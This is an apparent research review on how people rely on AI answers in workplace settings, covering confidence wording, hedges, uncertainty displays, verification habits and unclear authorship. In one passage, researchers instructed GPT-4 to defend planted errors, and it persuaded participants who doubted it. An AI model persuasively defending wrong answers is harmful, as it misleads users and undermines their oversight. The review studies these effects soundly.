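An agent can also decline to answer when it is unsure. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o this option and urged caution, it declined to answer 57% of the questions. The share of its answers that were right rose only from 64% to 69%.

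How confident a model sounds also depends on the form in which it answers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles about hidden objects. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. A careful speaker, asked whether it is in the blue box, would say it might be. In 300 uncertain cases like this, the model expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

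The 80% is the least reliable of these figures. The model gave its rating without first stating an answer, so it isn't clear what its 5s referred to. Qwen3-4B is also a small model, and the researchers ran it with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They cite other work in which larger models and reasoning reduced overconfidence. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that "95% sure" is more informative than "probably" just because it looks more exact.

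Small models do badly on numerical confidence in other tests too. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked two models with about three billion parameters to answer factual questions and give a confidence score from 0 to 99 after each answer. The calibration errors were 0.49 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.57 for Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers cut these errors to 0.11 and 0.02 by adjusting a few of the models' internal components while the models produced the scores. The models' lack of knowledge therefore did not make the inflated scores unavoidable.

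Agents in a channel usually express confidence in words rather than scores. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and state in words how sure they were. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 15% of the time on average, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. It was at least slightly more accurate with strong wording than with weaker wording. The two Llama models were wrong in 39% and 49% of their strongly worded answers, and their accuracy varied little with how sure they sounded.

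All of these models came out before 2026, and several are tiny by current standards, so their error rates shouldn't be read as those of the agents companies now use. The distinction between calibration and discrimination will stay relevant longer than those rates. An agent that is right 97% of the time and always sounds certain would have a small calibration error, but its readers would have no warning about the 3% of answers that are wrong.

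### What people infer from an ordinary explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Across the main experiments, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with an AI's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not see the model's internal confidence score. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

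With the explanations the models wrote by default, participants' estimates had calibration errors of 0.26 for GPT-3.5, 0.29 for PaLM 2 and 0.17 for GPT-4o mini. On the exam questions, most of this error came from believing the AI too much. Participants' discrimination, or ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, was about 0.6 for all three models, while the models' internal scores reached 0.75 to 0.78. In UC Irvine's announcement (2025), Steyvers called this "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know." The internal scores could help identify doubtful answers, but very little of that information reached people reading the explanations.

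Participants overestimated the model's accuracy partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They included many on which the models were unsure, so GPT-4o mini was right on only 63% of the trivia questions participants saw, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. Someone who had learned from experience that such a model is usually right would have overestimated it here. But the choice of questions doesn't explain nearly as well why participants had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, since a mixture of easy and hard questions should have made that easier.

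In further experiments, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in answers of three lengths. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording, for every model and both kinds of question. The researchers then worked out what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal score, by keeping only the ratings of answers where it did. For GPT-3.5, for example, a match meant "not sure" for scores up to 0.65 and "sure" for scores above 0.75.

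In the remaining ratings, calibration error was 0.15 for GPT-3.5, 0.23 for PaLM 2 and 0.11 for GPT-4o mini, and discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. This is the best evidence here that hedging can help readers tell good answers from bad, but it comes from a simulation in which no participant used a system that followed the rule. The researchers also picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. The exact cut-offs don't seem to have mattered much, since discrimination for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

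The instruction to sound unsure also changed the content of the explanations, not just their tone. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When the prompt asked it to explain briefly why it was not sure, it ended by endorsing a different, incorrect option. Some participants may therefore have been reacting to a weaker argument as well as to the hedge.

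Better judgement of the AI did not lead to better answers. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the AI's wording to its internal score did not improve their accuracy either. Most participants didn't know the subjects, so they could suspect the AI was wrong without knowing the right answer. Doubt is more useful at work, where a reader can run a test or ask the person who owns the code.

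### Lower reliance is not better judgement

Suppose a team accepts 80% of an agent's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Someone then adds "I may be mistaken" to every message, and acceptance falls to 65% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. This reduces over-reliance, but the team also uses less good advice, and the gap between the two rates is still 30 points. If the hedge appeared mainly on wrong answers, acceptance might stay at 80% for right answers and fall to 35% for wrong ones, widening the gap to 45 points.

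How much this matters depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, so that rejecting the agent's answer means choosing the other one. If half of the agent's answers are wrong, the team is right 65% of the time with or without the blanket hedge. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the blanket hedge would lower the team's accuracy from 77% to 65%, while the better-placed hedge would raise it to 78.5%. An experiment in which half of the AI's answers are wrong can therefore make general caution look harmless when it would lower accuracy with a good agent.

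Rathi and colleagues also tested people, in an experiment that isolated the effect of wording. Bilingual participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They relied less on hedged replies, but because they never saw the answers, the experiment can't show whether hedges help people spot wrong answers.

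People rely on replies with no confidence wording even more than on emphatic ones such as "It's definitely...", according to earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite. This is worrying because model replies rarely include such wording unless someone asks for it, so the style people rely on most is also the usual one. If an agent posts "Run the migration with the force flag", readers may take it as settled fact even though the post doesn't state how confident the agent is.

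The effect of a hedge can vary by language. Rathi and colleagues' participants were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English equivalent, probably because hedging is more routine in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but readers' greater reliance on hedged replies cancelled out the benefit. In an international company, a single standard way for an agent to express uncertainty may therefore work in one office and fail in another.

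The choice of words can matter within one language too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model's wrong answers more effectively than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. A hedge can also make an AI seem more credible. Rathi and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted an AI more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty.

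### Percentages, highlights and checking

Villavicencio and colleagues' own experiment is more useful for judging uncertainty displays, because participants saw complete answers, half of them wrong, and could check them. The 192 participants had university degrees and no medical job. Each answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, and could open the links in an answer or search the web. A quarter of the participants saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a single percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each reasoning step, or shading on the individual words where the model's uncertainty was higher.

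| What participants saw | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when the AI was wrong | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of uncertainty | 82% | 47% | 35 |
| One percentage for the whole answer | 77% | 56% | 21 |
| A percentage for each reasoning step | 82% | 51% | 31 |
| Shading on individual words | 88% | 58% | 30 |

None of the uncertainty displays helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The gap between how often people agreed with right answers and how often they agreed with wrong ones was largest in the group that saw no display, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI significantly more often overall than those who saw no display, and they agreed more with wrong answers as well as right ones. The single percentage had no significant effect on agreement, and overall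 accuracy was similar in all four groups.

A likely reason is the quality of the percentages. The researchers used common ways of estimating uncertainty and did not screen out poor estimates, because they wanted the displays to resemble what current systems produce. Such estimates are often too high when the answer is wrong, and a high percentage gives people another reason to accept a wrong answer. Steyvers and colleagues got better results in their simulation by tying the wording to an internal score that distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Together, the two experiments suggest that readers respond to confidence cues and that how much they benefit depends mainly on how good the cues are, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

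Participants who saw a percentage for each step also opened fewer links and made fewer web searches than those who saw no uncertainty. One said the tool seemed to have already summarised all the key information. These participants were also less confident in their own final answers. In a team that relies on readers to catch an agent's mistakes, a detailed display of uncertainty could do harm by making it look as if the checking has already been done.

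### Length, reasons and the look of evidence

Polished writing can raise people's confidence in an answer even when it doesn't claim certainty. Steyvers and colleagues compared long answers (typically 64 to 115 words), short answers (typically 24 to 34 words) and answers of about nine words that gave no reasons. Participants believed the long answers most and the ones without reasons least. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two was 0.54 with the long answers and 0.57 with the shortest, and the data favour "no difference" by about four to one.

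Length may therefore explain some of the trust that participants placed in the talkative AI in Maier and colleagues' study. If giving reasons makes people weigh an agent's advice more heavily, it does so for bad advice too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were correct or incorrect.

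In that experiment, people over-relied on the AI less when its text included links to sources or when its incorrect explanations contained inconsistencies, both of which give a reader something to check. Some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants similarly said that broken links had alerted them to the AI's mistakes. Editing out contradictions before an agent posts could therefore remove one of the few clues that would alert someone who doesn't know the subject to a mistake.

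Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write so persuasively. Developers train them on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long and detailed ones. A model also produces its text in order, so once it has stated an answer, the explanation that follows is likely to fit it. If the second idea is right, asking an agent to justify its answer afterwards is a poor test of that answer.

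References to authority can make a claim seem supported without providing any evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of AI answers and user replies from real conversations with chatbots. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of the answers in those pairs, 32% invoked research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Some of the saved conversations may have lost their links, so the real difference could be smaller.

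The same records offer rare evidence from outside an experiment of how people respond to hedges. In 71% of the cases, users went on without questioning the answer. When users did question it, Biswas and Lin classed the response as either checking, such as "What is your source?", or challenging, such as "No, the notice says Monday". Expressions of uncertainty were the only feature they examined that went with more checking relative to challenging, and the difference was small. It also appeared in technical help alone, which is close to what many workplace agents do. However, models presumably hedge more on hard questions, and users may check those answers more anyway. The logs also don't show whether the questioned answers were the wrong ones.

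### Confidence cues in a shared channel

All of these experiments had one reader per answer, and Biswas and Lin's users were talking to the chatbot themselves. In a channel, people often skim, so they may miss a hedge in the fourth sentence. A colleague who summarizes the thread for a manager can easily leave it out. None of these studies tested whether readers pass a hedge on to others, so it is unknown how much of an agent's expressed uncertainty reaches the rest of a team.

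Confidence seems to pass from an AI to the people who use it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the AI's expressed confidence. Participants' confidence stayed raised after the AI was gone, and feedback on their performance only partly reduced the effect. An engineer who reads an agent's confident answer may therefore repeat it in a meeting as something they are sure of. Listeners who know the engineer would have good reason to take that confidence seriously, but no way of knowing that it came from an agent.

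Uncertainty can also get lost when an agent reads what people write. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that 19 language models gave expressions of probability higher ratings than people typically do, and that the models varied most on the word "possible". If a colleague writes that it is "possible" the old interface will be removed in March, an agent may think this is more likely than the colleague meant and plan around it. A team at Google found a similar problem with out-of-date material when its agent cited old notes as settled. The mismatch could also make people too cautious when they read an agent's posts. If an agent writes "possible" for something it rates as fairly likely, readers will come away with a lower estimate than the agent's.

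## When do people act on wrong answers from an AI?

Suppose an agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions in a channel and gets 90 right. A reader who accepts every answer catches none of the agent's 10 errors but also scores 90, so a high score is not necessarily a sign of good judgement. Two colleagues each reject 12 of the agent's answers and choose the opposite, but get different results.

| Reader | Answers accepted | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Final score |
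|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 |
| Rejects 6 wrong answers and 6 right ones | 88 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 90 | 90 |
| Rejects 1 wrong answer and 11 right ones | 88 | 1 of 10 | 11 of 90 | 80 |

The first two readers have the same score, but only the second provides real oversight. The second and third rely on the agent equally often, but the second catches six times as many errors. So neither a team's accuracy nor its total reliance on an agent shows whether anyone is catching mistakes. Researchers therefore score over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

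Trying to catch an AI's errors can leave a reader with fewer right answers. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each assessment. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors (55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest), but they also disagreed with 10% of the correct assessments. If an agent gets 90 of 100 answers right, a reader with the same overall rates would catch 4.4 of its 10 errors but reject 9 of its right answers, and so finish with about 85 right instead of 90. At those rates, overriding the agent lowers the score whenever the agent is right more than about 81% of the time. Doubt is still useful, because a reader can look into a suspicious answer before rejecting it, and one missed error may do more harm than nine unnecessary checks.

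Accurate agents make too few mistakes for researchers to study easily. If an agent is right 98% of the time, it takes about 500 questions to produce 10 errors. Many experimenters therefore plant errors, often in half of the answers. Their results show what people do when they meet a wrong answer, but not how often that happens at work.

### From doubt to reliance

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reviews research relevant to the AI systems that organisations offer to customers, patients and staff. It distinguishes reliance from skepticism (realising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it against another source), both of which can come before reliance. Other studies often fail to separate the three. A person can be skeptical of an answer, try to verify it and still rely on it. For example, a salesperson might suspect that an agent has misstated a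 customer's refund terms, open the contract, misread the clause and promise the refund anyway.

All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. So when participants accept a wrong answer, researchers often can't tell whether those participants never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. A company would need to know which happened to choose a remedy, because a link to the source may help someone who already has doubts but not someone who has none. The review also found few studies of organisations' own AI advisors in real use.

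In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what people do before they accept an error. They logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people from two universities working with GPT-4. Participants ranked items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted a wrong ranking in the first task, 11 altered facts in the second and 20 false travel details in the third, and instructed the model to defend these errors.

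In the travel task, participants who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing them. Those who kept few errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the pasted text. In the summary and travel tasks, some participants began by reading the instructions carefully, but this pattern never appeared in the groups that relied on the model most.

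Some people who relied heavily on the model had doubts. In the ranking task, nine participants paused and questioned the model, with messages such as "But there is no air on the moon?", but they still tended to adopt its ranking. One said that after they discussed the disagreement, "it convinced me". An agent without instructions to persist might have admitted the mistake.

These patterns are correlations, some from small groups. Liu and colleagues told participants to use the model and gave them 15 minutes per task, and acknowledge that some of the copying may have been a response to the deadline.

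### Deferring when you don't know

An influential 2022 experiment found that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. This suggested that people could supervise a model that knew more than they did. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation, that people answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who got it wrong (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best. This evidence is indirect, since harder questions may also lead to longer conversations.

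A reader can get good results without evaluating an agent's answers, by answering the questions they know and deferring to the agent on the rest. Suppose a reader knows the answers to 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions and would score about 65 by guessing the other 70. The agent is right 75% of the time, both on the questions the reader knows and on the rest. If the reader defers on the 70, the score is 30 + 52.5, or about 82. That is higher than either would score alone, and the reader has corrected seven or eight of the agent's 25 errors.

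Suppose a better agent gets all 30 of those questions right and misses only 10 of the other 70. The same strategy gives a score of 90, which the agent would have scored alone. The reader catches no errors because they are all on questions where the reader defers. This is why Recchia and colleagues argue that the strategy stops providing oversight as models improve.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they rated how likely each option was, saw GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Participants were told that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received AI-written suggestions on what to look up.

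The model was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them. After about 16 hours of research each, they therefore scored no better than if they had accepted every answer. A similar score doesn't prove that they did accept every answer, as the opening table shows. But on average, their confidence in the model's wrong answers rose after they did their research, although their confidence in its right answers rose more.

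Participants' comments suggest why. Many treated finding nothing against the model's answer as evidence for it. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Failing to find a contradiction is weaker evidence for a beginner than for an expert, because a beginner may not know where to look. The AI's suggestions did little to help with this. For the questions the model got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

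An agent that carries out a whole task can make errors harder to find, because the mistake may be in a step that nobody reads. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals a coding agent and 30 minutes to complete a task that a US software company had used to hire data scientists. The participants had to build a model to predict which employees would leave, using data that, as stated in the instructions, didn't record who had left.

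Given only the instructions, the agent invented a measure of who was likely to leave, then made the basic mistake of predicting that measure from the same data it had used to create it. This is like defining unhappy employees as those who attend few meetings, then finding that meeting attendance predicts unhappiness. The resulting accuracy of around 90% or more looked impressive but didn't show that the model could predict who would leave. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this error.

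Novices more often handed decisions to the agent, while experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. A manager who judged the work by how complete it looked could therefore have preferred the worse analysis. Ma and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses to test, since 20 participants are too few to establish them.

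People who don't know an answer can also say so. At work, this is often the most useful response because it leads them to ask a colleague who does know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that AI advice almost eliminates this response. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

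In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does for most readers of a channel. With no money at stake, participants declined to answer 35% of the time without the advice and 1% of the time with it. The share of correct answers was 27% without the advice and 7% with it, so the AI led people to give up right answers they would otherwise have given. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 for each wrong one, those with AI advice declined 7% of the time and got 14% right. Both figures were well below those for people with the same incentives and no advice. Whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much is untested, but accepting its answers would often be sensible.

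### "Cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The paper distinguishes this from giving a tool a specific task as part of one's own reasoning, such as using a calculator. In three experiments, participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

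Participants could consult ChatGPT within the survey as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The table shows how often participants followed ChatGPT's answer when they opened the chat. They opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles in the first two experiments.

| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap (percentage points) |
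|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or reward | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| 3: reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The 79.8% in the first experiment is the share of wrong answers that participants followed when they opened the chat. They opened it on 53% of the puzzles for which the AI had a wrong answer ready, so they consulted and followed it on about 42% of those puzzles. Some of these people would have made the same mistake alone, because the AI always gave the tempting wrong answer, and participants without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Shaw and Nave didn't collect answers before participants consulted the AI, so they can't separate these people from those the AI misled.

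Participants' accuracy is a better measure of the harm. In the first experiment, participants without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, so right answers raised the score by about 25 points and wrong answers lowered it by about 14. If these effects stayed the same at other error rates, access to the AI would raise the average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. A team's results could therefore improve after it adopts an agent, even though its members accept most of the wrong answers they get when they consult it. They would probably feel more confident too, since access to the AI raised participants' confidence from 65% to 77% even though half of its answers were wrong.

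Time pressure didn't make participants more likely to follow wrong answers. Its main effect seems to have been to make the right one harder to find. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, those with 30 seconds rejected its answer and solved the puzzle correctly 6% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than those with no limit. Some of those who didn't follow the AI may have run out of time, which Shaw and Nave counted as a wrong answer. At work, someone dealing with an outage may distrust an agent's suggested command but have no time to find a better one.

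Rewards and feedback had a much larger effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They followed fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, so they were judging the answers better, not just being more cautious. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. They solved 46% of the puzzles when the AI was wrong, compared with 64% on a puzzle they did without it.

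The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because participants got both or neither. Immediate feedback is rare at work, where an engineer may not learn for weeks that a database setting was wrong. In the experiment, feedback showed participants that following the AI often led to mistakes, but feedback on an agent that is right 98% of the time would mostly encourage people to accept its answers.

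Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its wrong answers. People who did well on a short reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to do so.

### What checking costs

Not checking can be a reasonable choice. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches half of an agent's errors, and acting on an error wastes two hours. If the agent is right 90% of the time, checking saves an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × 120 = 6 minutes per answer, slightly more than the five it takes. If the agent is right 98% of the time, checking saves only 1.2 minutes. A good record gives people a sensible reason to stop checking, but the rare errors are then more likely to get through.

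In a shared channel, each person can reasonably skip checking an answer even when a check would save the team time. If six colleagues would each lose two hours by acting on the same wrong answer, a five-minute check of the better agent's answer saves the team an average of 7.2 minutes, but it saves each reader only 1.2 minutes.

The evidence that people check an agent's answers less when it has a good record is indirect, because none of these experiments varied an agent's record over time. One of Recchia and colleagues' participants wrote that they leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

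People who know that AI makes mistakes don't always check for them. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of survey respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified its output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. Those who didn't check mostly seemed to lack knowledge of the subject, so the people least able to notice an error while reading may also be the least likely to verify the answer. Even people with a professional duty to check sometimes fail to do so. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* notes that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had invented.

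In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) showed 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong. Participants could click a button to search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for every question and 63 never visited one, although some of those 63 asked the chatbot more questions or consulted another AI tool. The study detected no difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. People who trusted chatbots more checked ordinary websites less. Whether people checked an answer therefore depended mostly on their own habits.

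Visiting a greater number of ordinary websites didn't make participants more accurate. One likely reason is that the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in the search results, so anyone who looked it up could easily find a page with the same answer. The same thing can happen at work when an agent takes its answer from an outdated company wiki page. An employee who searches the wiki finds the same page and thinks it confirms the answer.

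All of the chatbot's answers came with working links that could make checking easier, but the linked pages made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited.

### Rejecting right answers

People can also make mistakes by relying on an AI too little. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer. This helped them when the chatbot was wrong but hurt them when it was right. Their agreement with the chatbot was more strongly related to this belief than to whether its answer was correct. Trust improved accuracy when the chatbot was right and reduced it when the chatbot was wrong, so it had no significant effect overall. Telling staff to trust an agent less may therefore only replace some mistakes with others. That can be worthwhile for a command that deletes data, where one wrong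 answer could do serious harm, but not for a question about where to find a form.

Many people miss a right answer because they never ask for it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with access to the AI failed to solve 29% of the puzzles for which the AI had the right answer. By a rough calculation from the published rates, about 25 of those 29 percentage points came from people who never opened the chat, and about 4 came from people who saw the answer and rejected it. People should miss fewer right answers this way in a shared channel, where they see an agent's answer without asking.

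Even people who do ask an AI can fail to benefit. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a medical experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten clinical scenarios. The language models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual resources. The review attributes this gap to a breakdown in the interaction between people and the models. An agent's high score in a company's own tests is therefore weak evidence that staff who consult it will reach the right answer.

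## What happens when readers cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote the answer?

In most experiments so far, researchers told participants whether their advice came from an AI or a person. Readers of a workplace channel often have less information about the source. When the colleague who handles billing posts "Restart the billing service before you run the export", the advice may come from years of running exports, an agent may have posted it through the colleague's account, or the colleague may have pasted it from a chatbot.

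### No name, the wrong name or two authors

Some messages have no clear author, such as an unsigned paragraph on an internal wiki, a forwarded summary, or a post from "ops-help", an account that could belong to a script or to whoever is on support that day. Readers can only guess from the content and style who wrote them, and so how reliable they are.

Readers who can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote an estimate lose little accuracy if they allow for that uncertainty when weighting it. Suppose an engineer's own estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 20 hours. An unsigned estimate is equally likely to come from a specialist, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 hours, or an agent, whose errors have a standard deviation of 20. The best weight is 0.8 for the specialist's estimate and 0.5 for the agent's. An engineer who doesn't know the author can average the two error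 variances, (100 + 400) / 2 = 250, and use a weight of 400 / (400 + 250), or about 0.62. The final estimate's errors then have a standard deviation of 12.4 hours, compared with 11.8 for an engineer who always knows the author.

Being wrong about the author leads to larger errors. When an agent posts through a colleague's account, readers assume that the message comes from someone who knows the system and would be embarrassed to get it wrong. If the engineer gives the agent's estimate a weight of 0.8, which is right for the specialist's estimate, the final error is 16.5 hours instead of 14.1. The opposite mistake increases the error by a similar amount. If the engineer mistakes the specialist's estimate for an agent's and gives it a weight of 0.5, the error is 11.2 hours instead of 8.9.

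Many AI answers that people pass on to colleagues have been partly edited by the sender, so neither "AI" nor the sender's name describes the result. Readers can usually infer that the sender saw the text, but not which parts they checked. The likely mistake is to trust the whole message as much as they trust the sender. Someone who knows databases well may have corrected the query and never looked at the sentence about customer contracts below it. A reader who recognizes a chatbot's phrasing can also wrongly ignore the whole message, including the corrected query.

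### Does the writing style reveal the source?

An August 2026 experiment, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, separated the writing style of advice from the source shown to readers. In it, 285 US adults each rated advice on four of eight personal finance problems. The problems differed in their stakes, how much the outcome depended on future events, and whether there was an accepted right answer.

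For each problem, the researchers prepared three versions of the advice with the same facts, numbers, core reasoning and recommendation. The AI version was impersonal and used many if-then statements. The expert version sounded measured and professional and appealed to general principles, and the peer version read like a forum post, with an anecdote. Some participants saw the matching label ("AI Financial Assistant", "Certified Financial Planner" or "Online Community Forum"), some saw a wrong label, and some saw none. They rated the advice on ten seven-point scales covering its clarity, risks and quality, and their willingness to follow it.

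Averaged over all the labels, participants rated the expert style more favourably than the AI style on every scale except how well the advice acknowledged risks (nine of ten scales, d = 0.20 to 0.47). With no label, they still rated the expert style more favourably on eight scales, with a difference of up to d = 0.60 for how well the advice fitted the person's situation. So the AI style's lower ratings didn't depend on readers seeing the word "AI". Without a label, participants also found the peer style more readable than the AI style, but thought its source knew less.

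The researchers conclude that participants could distinguish the styles without a label. This is a weaker finding than recognizing the author, which the researchers did not ask participants to do. A difference of d = 0.60 means that a randomly chosen rating of the expert version would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI version only about 66% of the time, if the ratings follow a bell curve. For the smallest of the eight differences, the figure is about 58%. The researchers also designed the three styles to contrast, but an agent at work can write like an expert if someone asks it to.

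Correct labels made little difference, and the effect of wrong ones is less clear than the paper suggests. Participants thought the AI-style advice fitted the situation better when it was wrongly labelled than when it was unlabelled (d = 0.42), but a correct AI label raised this rating almost as much (d = 0.40). Only the wrong label significantly affected ratings of overall quality (d = 0.42, compared with 0.31 for the correct label), but these figures are too close to show that false labels influence readers more than true ones. Neither label significantly changed how willing people were to follow the AI-style advice.

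The researchers also compared the styles under each label. The differences were clearest under the AI label, where participants rated the expert style as more readable than the AI style (d = 0.49) and less likely to mislead (d = 0.47). Under the expert label, the styles differed mainly in readability. The researchers suggest that an AI label makes people read more critically, while an expert label encourages them to defer. If so, people would scrutinize an AI's answer less under a respected colleague's name than under the agent's own. However, this analysis was only descriptive, and the readability gap was larger under the expert label (d = 0.57).

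The experiment measured ratings and intentions, and no participant made a financial decision. It also didn't vary whether the advice was sound, so it can't show whether a label helps people catch bad advice.

### How well people recognise AI text

People who use AI tend to assume that others can tell. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients who hire freelancers. Of the freelancers, 63.5% thought clients could identify AI use most of the time just by looking at the work. The clients were much less sure, rating their confidence in spotting it at 3.11 out of 5, barely above the midpoint.

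In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which people increasingly failed to tell AI text from human writing, including people who knew a lot about language models. Readers also mistake humans for AI. In Maier and colleagues' live chats, only 64% of those with a human advisor believed the advisor was human.

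Recent figures on how accurately readers can identify AI-written messages in short workplace exchanges are hard to find, but an invented example shows why even a reader who is fairly good at it should be careful. Suppose an AI wrote 30 of the 100 messages in a channel. The reader correctly suspects 21 of those (70%) and wrongly suspects 14 of the 70 human messages (20%). People therefore wrote 14 of the 35 messages the reader suspects (40%), and the reader misses nine of the AI messages.

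Experience may not correct this, because readers seldom find out when they have mistaken an AI's message for a person's. One of Hwang and colleagues' interviewees, who also taught, could tell when students used AI and assumed that clients could do the same, but a teacher knows only about the students whose AI use was obvious enough to catch.

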